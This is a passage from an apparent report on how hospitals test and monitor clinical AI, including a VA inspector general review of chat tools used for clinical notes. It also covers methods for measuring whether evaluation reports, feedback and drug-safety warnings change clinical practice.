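| Part of a multi-hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the leading health-record supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
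| Using another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in testing between group and independent hospitals grew between 2023 and 2024. The share of group hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%. Independent hospitals were much less likely to use predictive AI (37% against 86%), so fewer of their patients encounter it, but those who do are more likely to encounter a system that nobody has tested locally.

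Most hospitals that did not report an evaluation said they did not know whether the hospital had done one. For accuracy, 15% answered "don't know" and only about 3% said they had tested none of their models. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT. If that person does not know whether anyone has tested a model, a bad result may not reach the people who could switch it off.

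Chang and colleagues did not ask hospitals why they left models untested, but shortages of money and staff are likely reasons. IHI writes that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, and that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. A separate *Health Affairs* study, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. An independent hospital has to pay the whole salary of a data scientist, a cost that a group can spread over many hospitals.

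The survey figures may also make monitoring look more rigorous than it is. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people at most institutions described improvised methods. One informatics chief at a major academic centre said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that staff then settled on checking a model at least once a year. A hospital with that policy could truthfully say it monitors its AI, but a fault might go unnoticed for nearly a year.

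Chang and colleagues also did not ask what hospitals did with their evaluation results, so a hospital that found a serious fault and ignored it would count as having evaluated the model, just like one that switched the model off.

Language models are even harder to test, because their answers often have no single correct version. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reaches that conclusion from an analysis of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025. For now, IHI suggests structured reviews by clinicians and feedback from users.

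### Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a large organisation that had no route for findings about a system its clinicians were using. It gave staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they could use with patients' information. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, warned in January of a possible risk to patients, and the watchdog's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gave the full findings in June.

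Staff had shared 135 prompts (instructions for the tools) through an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising care. VA did not check these prompts or what the tools produced from them. The inspectors cited a study of AI clinical documentation in which the hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That study did not test VA's tools, so their error rate is unknown.

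VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from clinical visits. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", which meant testing before launch, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. It did not class the chat tools this way, although most of the clinical prompts were for similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool can write a new entry for a patient's record.

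The AI leaders were following a federal memo's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One told the inspectors that the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the same memo requires safeguards in proportion to risk, and individual doctors cannot see whether a popular prompt produces the same mistake at 50 hospitals. Approving every question a doctor might type would be impractical, but VA could test a few standard prompts for clinical notes and leave low-risk uses alone. Notes accounted for most of the clinical prompts in the sample.

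The patient safety reporting system that VA shares with the Defense Department's health agency had no category for AI. VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense agency had made no formal decision. VA's AI leaders had not consulted the safety centre when they introduced the AI tools. VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not check them for errors later.

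The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in any they searched. That is very weak evidence that the tools were safe. If an AI summary led to a wrong drug dose, staff would probably report it as a medication error and might not know that a colleague had used AI. Without reports to count, VA could not have set a threshold for suspending the tools or noticed when they crossed it.

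The inspectors did not recommend suspension. They asked VA to define which clinical uses it permits, to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and to make AI part of its existing safety programmes. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two fully, with a target of April 2027 for all three. Some changes came sooner. After the January warning, VA gave the safety centre a place on its AI assessment subcommittee. The centre planned to add an AI category in the next update of the reporting system and to run a campaign to help staff recognise AI-related errors.

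A target date 15 months after the first warning is slow for software that changes so quickly. When the inspectors reviewed the tools, neither could search the web, so the tools' information could be out of date. VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, which may fix some errors but introduce others, such as advice from an unreliable site. In the meantime, VA could reduce the risk by limiting the tools to drafts that a clinician checks against the record, and by marking each AI-assisted note so that staff can find it later.

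VA's planned guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. The penalties may discourage careless use, but a doctor who fears punishment has a reason to hide that an error began with a chat tool. VA would learn more if it protected staff who promptly report their own mistakes.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the original material. VA's clinicians had no such tested prompts for patients' notes.

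## Measuring whether an evaluation changed practice

The VA accepted its inspectors' recommendations, but that does not show that any patient's notes became more accurate. Several steps lie between a finding and a benefit to patients, and any of them can fail.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose an audit finds that software misses collapsed lungs on X-rays from portable machines. People could later say that the audit "had an effect" in five different senses:

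| Outcome | Records that would show it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The right people received the report | Dated acknowledgement, committee minutes | Whether they did anything |
| The developer or hospital changed the product or its settings | Version log, hazard log, dated record of alert thresholds | Whether the change is in use |
| The change reached the sites in use | Version and threshold installed at each site, with dates | Whether clinicians work differently |
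| Clinicians acted differently | Correct and incorrect overrides, time from X-ray to a radiologist's reading | Whether patients benefited |
| Patients fared better | Delayed diagnoses, complications, deaths | Whether the audit was the reason |

Epic changed its sepsis model, but in May 2025 most of the model's customers were still running the old version. Penda's clinicians wrote better notes with AI Consult, but their patients did not clearly recover better. If each of the five steps from finding to patient benefit succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of findings would help patients.

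Researchers often don't report how clinical AI was implemented. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* examined 64 randomised trials of AI in healthcare. In 38% of them, the researchers reported nothing about implementation, such as whether staff used the system as intended, and only 9% of the trials covered adoption. If a trial without this information shows no benefit, readers cannot tell whether the model was poor or staff ignored it.

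*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes a case in which researchers measured whether clinicians accepted an AI system's alerts, a step between the system's output and the quality of care. The system identified many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts, and measures of care quality did not significantly improve. A more accurate model would probably have made little difference in this case.

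Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a model can stay accurate after a successful launch but lose its benefit because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. They recommend tracking patients' outcomes as well as the model's performance, but warn that neither can establish cause without a comparison group.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

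Comparing results before and after a report arrived is the simplest way to judge it, but tends to overstate its effect.

Developers update their products even when no one outside evaluates them, so the later improvements in Epic's sepsis model and Moscow's mammography software are hard to attribute to outside evaluations. Clinical practice also changes for other reasons, such as when a hospital hires more radiologists or a new guideline recommends testing more patients.

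A third problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a better one. Suppose 20 hospitals use software that has a true error rate of 5% at every site. Each hospital audits 200 cases and expects 10 errors, but chance alone will give the unluckiest hospital about 16, or 8%. If an evaluator sends that hospital a critical report, its next audit will probably find about 10 errors. The error rate will seem to have fallen by more than a third, although nothing has changed. Evaluators are especially likely to credit their reports for such improvements because they usually write to the hospitals with the worst results.

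*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* finds that many studies of deployed models use before-and-after or time-series designs, which are vulnerable to these problems. Only a few trials have randomised whole groups, such as hospital wards.

### Adding a second hospital

A comparison hospital helps to separate the report's effect from everything else. In this invented example, two hospitals use the same sepsis alert, and only Hospital A receives a report that it produces too many false alarms:

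| Alerts per 1,000 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (received the report) | 180 | 90 | −90 |
| Hospital B (did not) | 180 | 150 | −30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −60 |

Something other than the report, perhaps a software update, reduced alerts by 30 at Hospital B and could have done the same at Hospital A. If the two hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount, at most 60 of the 90 fewer alerts at Hospital A can be due to the report. If Hospital A had already planned to raise its threshold, some or all of that 60-alert reduction would have happened anyway. The comparison can also underestimate the report's effect if, for example, a doctor at Hospital B heard about the report from a friend at Hospital A and acted on it, because part of Hospital B's reduction would then be due to the report.

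Chance also affects the difference. If each figure came from 1,000 admissions, the plausible range for the difference would be about 16 to 104. That range is too narrow, because it allows for chance differences between patients but not for how whole hospitals vary from year to year. A study with one hospital in each group cannot measure that variation, however many patients it includes.

Fewer alerts may not be an improvement, either. Suppose 20% of Hospital A's alerts were correct before the report and 30% afterwards. The alert would have identified 36 patients with sepsis per 1,000 admissions before the report and 27 afterwards. Staff would have 81 fewer false alarms to deal with, but the alert would miss nine more patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of those nine the staff would recognise without the alert.

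### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after an event instead of one of each. Analysts fit a line to the earlier measurements, extend it past the event, and compare it with what happened. A common version is:

alerts in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *after* + *d* × *months since the report*

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the existing monthly trend. *After* is 0 before the report and 1 from then on, so *c* is the immediate change in level. The last term is also 0 before the report, so *d* is any change in the trend.

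Suppose Hospital A's alerts had been falling by 5 a month for a year before the report, while Hospital B's had been steady at 180. If those trends had continued for the next 12 months, Hospital A would have gone from 180 to 120 and Hospital B would have stayed at 180. The actual figures, 90 and 150, are each 30 below the forecast, so the estimated effect of the report is zero. The earlier estimate of 60 came entirely from Hospital A's existing decline, which could not be detected from two measurements.

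Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, used this method to study regulators' drug warnings. For each warning, they used 24 months of prescriptions to forecast prescribing over the following year, then subtracted the change in a country whose regulator had not issued a similar warning. When they could not find a suitable country, they used an earlier period. They preferred comparison countries where doctors were unlikely to have heard about the warning, and they excluded warnings that coincided with other measures.

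Clinical AI suits this method in one respect, because the software can log every alert and override. But the method assumes that the old trend would have continued, and a developer that releases a new version every few months keeps changing that trend. The analysis therefore needs the version log as much as the alert counts.

### Releasing reports in stages or at random

An evaluator that has tested one product at 12 hospitals could send reports to three randomly chosen hospitals each quarter, so that every hospital has its own report within a year. The hospitals still waiting would serve as the comparison. If a product update or new guideline changed practice at all 12, the evaluator would see the change at the waiting hospitals too and would not mistake it for an effect of the reports.

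This design can measure what hospitals do locally, such as changing thresholds or training staff, but it cannot easily measure what the developer does. If the developer responded to the first three reports by correcting the product everywhere, the hospitals still waiting for their reports would improve at the same time, and the study could find no effect even though the reports had worked. To measure developers' responses, evaluators would have to randomise developers or products, and there may be very few of them.

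No one should hide a dangerous fault to run an experiment. Evaluators can send every hospital the warning immediately and randomise only the extra help, such as an action plan or a follow-up call. Comparing the hospitals would then show the effect of the extra help, but not of the warning itself.

Searches found no trial or quasi-experiment in which reporting an evaluation of clinical AI was itself the intervention. Research on monitoring is still at an early stage. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources that described monitoring methods in enough detail to include, but only nine covered methods that had been tested or used in clinical practice. Of the 39, a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations.

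The closest trial randomised who received prompt evaluation reports, but the reports assessed doctors' care rather than clinical AI. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. A language model checked whether each patient's care met SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for sepsis, and staff reviewed its conclusions. Half of the physicians received an email about each case soon after the patient's discharge, with reasons for any failure and advice on how to improve. The others received feedback only if the hospital happened to select the case for public reporting, typically three or four months later.

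Care met the measure for 82.9% of patients in the prompt-feedback group and 70.1% in the other group. The plausible range for the improvement was 2.5 to 23.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from a requirement to give a large volume of fluid or record a good reason not to. Prompt feedback reduced failures on that item (1.7% against 13.2%), but it did not significantly change how many patients received the full volume. Some physicians may only have documented their reasons better. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly between the groups, though the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

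### Trials of audit and feedback

The San Diego trial adds to a long history of research on audit and feedback, which means measuring professionals' practice and telling them the results. Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research, covers 292 randomised trials in the latest version of its review *Audit and feedback*. Most of the recipients were doctors, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues published this version in March 2025, but the trials they analysed date from June 2020 or earlier.

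In comparisons between feedback and no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, meaning clinicians did the recommended thing about once more in every 37 opportunities. The middle half of results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of comparisons practice stayed the same or got worse. The mean improvement was higher, at 6.2 points, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 8.2. The mean gives more weight to larger studies, and a minority of large gains can raise it without moving the median much.

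The typical effect has shrunk since the previous edition. According to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, that edition covered 140 trials and found a median improvement of 4.3 points, with the middle half of results between 0.5 and 16 points.

Effects were larger where practice had been poor to begin with and where feedback came with other help, such as training or reminders. They were also larger when the feedback:

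- described the individual's own practice instead of the team's
- compared it with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew
- allowed discussion instead of relying on a lecture or document
- came with support and a specific plan for improvement

Comparison with the average of all peers made no clear difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. This surprised the reviewers because the previous edition had found the opposite. Researchers may repeat feedback more often when a habit is hard to change.

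Most of these patterns come from comparing separate trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. But trials that directly compared versions of feedback support two of the reviewers' recommendations, which are to compare clinicians with their peers and to help them identify and act on the most important problems. The reviewers also judged that 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

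### Did safety warnings change what doctors did?

Regulators' warnings are closer to AI evaluations in that they concern a product rather than the clinician's performance. Morrow and colleagues studied 24 drug warnings issued in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US between 2009 and 2015. After the 20 warnings that gave no advice about doses, use of the drug fell by 5.8% more than expected on average, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 10.9%. The four that gave dose advice had no clear effect, but four are too few to rule one out.

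Specific instructions did not clearly make warnings more effective. Morrow and colleagues cite an earlier review of British warnings in which prescribing changed by 34% after advice to restrict a drug and by 11% after advice only to be aware of a risk, but they found no significant difference of this kind in their own data. They also note that earlier research concentrated on a few types of drug and suffered from publication bias, which may have made warnings look more effective than they were.

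de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications*, reviewed 60 publications about safety letters that European regulators had sent to health professionals. They separated what the professionals knew from what they prescribed, how they monitored patients and what happened to the patients. Only 30 of 103 outcomes showed a high impact, meaning that at least three-quarters of the analyses found the intended effect.

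Clinicians may know about a warning, or change their overall behavior after it, without the warning having its intended effect. Researchers who surveyed doctors about valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a developing baby, found that they knew the risks well, but found only a limited effect on prescribing. Total prescriptions for a hormone pill fell after a letter about it, but the share going to the patients the letter was meant to protect did not improve. Similarly, if a hospital warned staff about portable X-rays, they might override the AI more often on all X-rays without catching more of the errors that prompted the warning.

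The period a study covers can also distort its estimate of a warning's effect. *Hysterectomy Practice Patterns in the Postmorcellation Era* followed 179,950 operations to remove the womb around the time of an FDA warning about power morcellators. These devices cut up tissue so that surgeons can remove it through a small opening, but they can spread an undetected cancer. The share of operations done through a large abdominal cut began to rise after a *Wall Street Journal* article, before the FDA acted. It levelled off after the warning and began to fall about a year later. In a comparison of the years before and after the warning, the rise would have looked like an effect of the warning, although it began earlier. A study that ended too soon would have missed the later fall.

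Warnings seem to be more effective at getting doctors to stop doing something than at getting them to go back to earlier patients. In 2010 and 2014, the FDA warned about filters that doctors place in a large vein to stop blood clots from reaching the lungs. *IVC Filters in Integrated Acute Pulmonary Embolism Management* reports that use of new filters had been rising in the US and fell after 2010. The FDA also wanted doctors to remove filters that patients no longer needed. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval Trends* (Ionescu, Anusim and colleagues, 2021) found that one American institution removed only 21% of retrievable filters within a year, even among those placed after the second warning. A hospital may likewise find it much harder to trace the patients its AI software misread than to correct the software.

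Making a drug harder to prescribe can change practice more than giving doctors information. Two Spanish studies examined fast-acting fentanyl, a strong opioid that doctors were prescribing outside its approved use in cancer pain. In Valencia, two regional reviews of patients' medication reduced prescribing, while a national warning did not (*Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*). The second review made such prescriptions harder to issue, and their number began to rise slowly again soon after it ended. In Tenerife, the first alert had a limited effect, but stricter measures in 2019 and 2021 reduced use immediately and substantially (*Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*).

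A warning can also change practice but turn out to be wrong, and it may do harm. A 2018 analysis linked paclitaxel, the drug on coated balloons used to widen blocked leg arteries, to more deaths, and the FDA warned against routine use of the balloons. Their share of procedures fell from 24.9% to 17.9% by 2019, according to Interventional News' *Study finds adverse outcomes after decreased use of paclitaxel-coated devices*. Later studies found no such danger, and the FDA reversed its warning in 2023. Patients treated between the warning and the pandemic had a higher death rate than earlier patients, though fewer major amputations. This comparison cannot prove that the warning caused the deaths.

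The FDA's warnings about antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in young people were meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely. A review described by Halsey (2024), in *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment*, instead found fewer diagnoses, visits and prescriptions for depression, and more drug poisonings and suicides. *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions* found that only 23 of 96 publications on European drug safety measures examined unintended consequences. In an earlier review by Goedecke et al. (2018), 55% of studies measured drug use and 27% measured patients' health.

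### What carries over to AI

The advice on how to deliver feedback probably applies here too, since the recipients are still busy professionals. A hospital is more likely to act on a report that gives the hospital's own error counts, compares them with those of the best site using the same product, and recommends a specific change. A trusted radiologist may persuade colleagues more easily than an email from the IT department would.

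The size of the effect in feedback trials does not carry over to reports on AI systems. In a typical feedback trial, hundreds of clinicians each decide whether to change a habit, and many do not. A hospital, by contrast, can change an alert threshold for every patient in an afternoon. A report may therefore have nearly its full effect at some sites and almost none at others, and an average of 2.7 points would poorly predict the effect at any one site.

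Improvement is easier to define and measure when feedback concerns a doctor's own practice than when it concerns an AI tool. A doctor who learns that they prescribe too many antibiotics knows to prescribe fewer, and an evaluator can count the prescriptions. A doctor who learns a tool's error rate still does not know which outputs to reject, and an evaluator cannot determine from a count of overrides whether care improved.

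Drug warnings also have an advantage over AI evaluations, because the drug stays the same while doctors absorb the warning. The studies that de Vries and colleagues reviewed came out a median of five years after the last warning letter they examined. By then, an AI developer could have replaced the model several times.

### When a useful alert looks worse

Predictive systems are also hard to evaluate because clinicians who act on a prediction may prevent the event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, a standard evaluation counts the alert as false.

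Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would develop shock without any alert. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. Once the alert goes live, doctors prevent shock in half of those 40:

| | Shadow mode | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who develop shock | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who develop shock | 10 | 10 |
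| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Total cases of shock | 50 | 30 |

The model has not changed, and it has helped to prevent 20 cases of shock, but its PPV has halved because the prevented cases count as false alarms. A hospital that judged it by accuracy alone might switch it off. The same distortion can make an evaluation that improved care appear to have made it worse. If a report persuades nurses to respond faster to a good alert, the next audit may find more "false" alarms than the last one.

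When doctors withhold treatment because of a prediction, they can make the prediction seem correct. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that guides the use of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The transplant patients go without ECMO and die. After the developer retrains the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

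van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when this can happen. In their simplified setting, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now use the model to decide whom to treat. Suppose that no one received a treatment before, and doctors now give it to high-risk patients to prevent a bad outcome. A fall in AUROC then means that the treatment helped, because high-risk patients' results have moved closer to everyone else's. A rise means that it did harm.

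They also showed that, in this setting, a model whose predicted risks match actual outcomes both before and after launch is useless for deciding on treatment. If the model had led doctors to help the high-risk patients, fewer of them would have had a bad outcome, and the old predictions would now be too high. Real hospitals are more complicated. Drift or a faulty update can also reduce accuracy, so a drop alone should not reassure anyone.

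This problem mainly affects predictions. When software flags a haemorrhage on a scan, later treatment does not change whether the software was right, because the scan shows what has already happened.

One way for hospitals to tell success from failure is to check how often staff followed the alerts, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest. Prevention cannot explain a large fall in accuracy if staff ignored nearly all the alerts, but it is a plausible explanation if they followed most of them and there were fewer cases of shock overall.

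Analysts can also adjust for treatment by evaluating the model only on untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this can work if the untreated patients resemble treated patients with the same recorded characteristics, or if any difference between them stays constant over time. But the more clinicians trust a model, the fewer untreated high-risk patients remain to test it on. If doctors treat 95 of 100 flagged patients, the five left untreated may be the ones who looked healthiest. In the paper's simulations, too much trust in a model could make analysts slower to discover that it had deteriorated.

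*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers the same problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Patients with high scores tend to receive more follow-up care. The paper treats monitoring as a way to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as to estimate accuracy.

The most dependable solution is to hide the alert for a random group of patients or wards, as MetroHealth did in its sepsis trial. Results from that group show how accurate the model is when its alerts do not prompt treatment, and comparing outcomes between the groups shows whether the alert helps. The best time to do this is when a hospital first introduces the system or a major new version, before withholding the alert comes to seem unethical.
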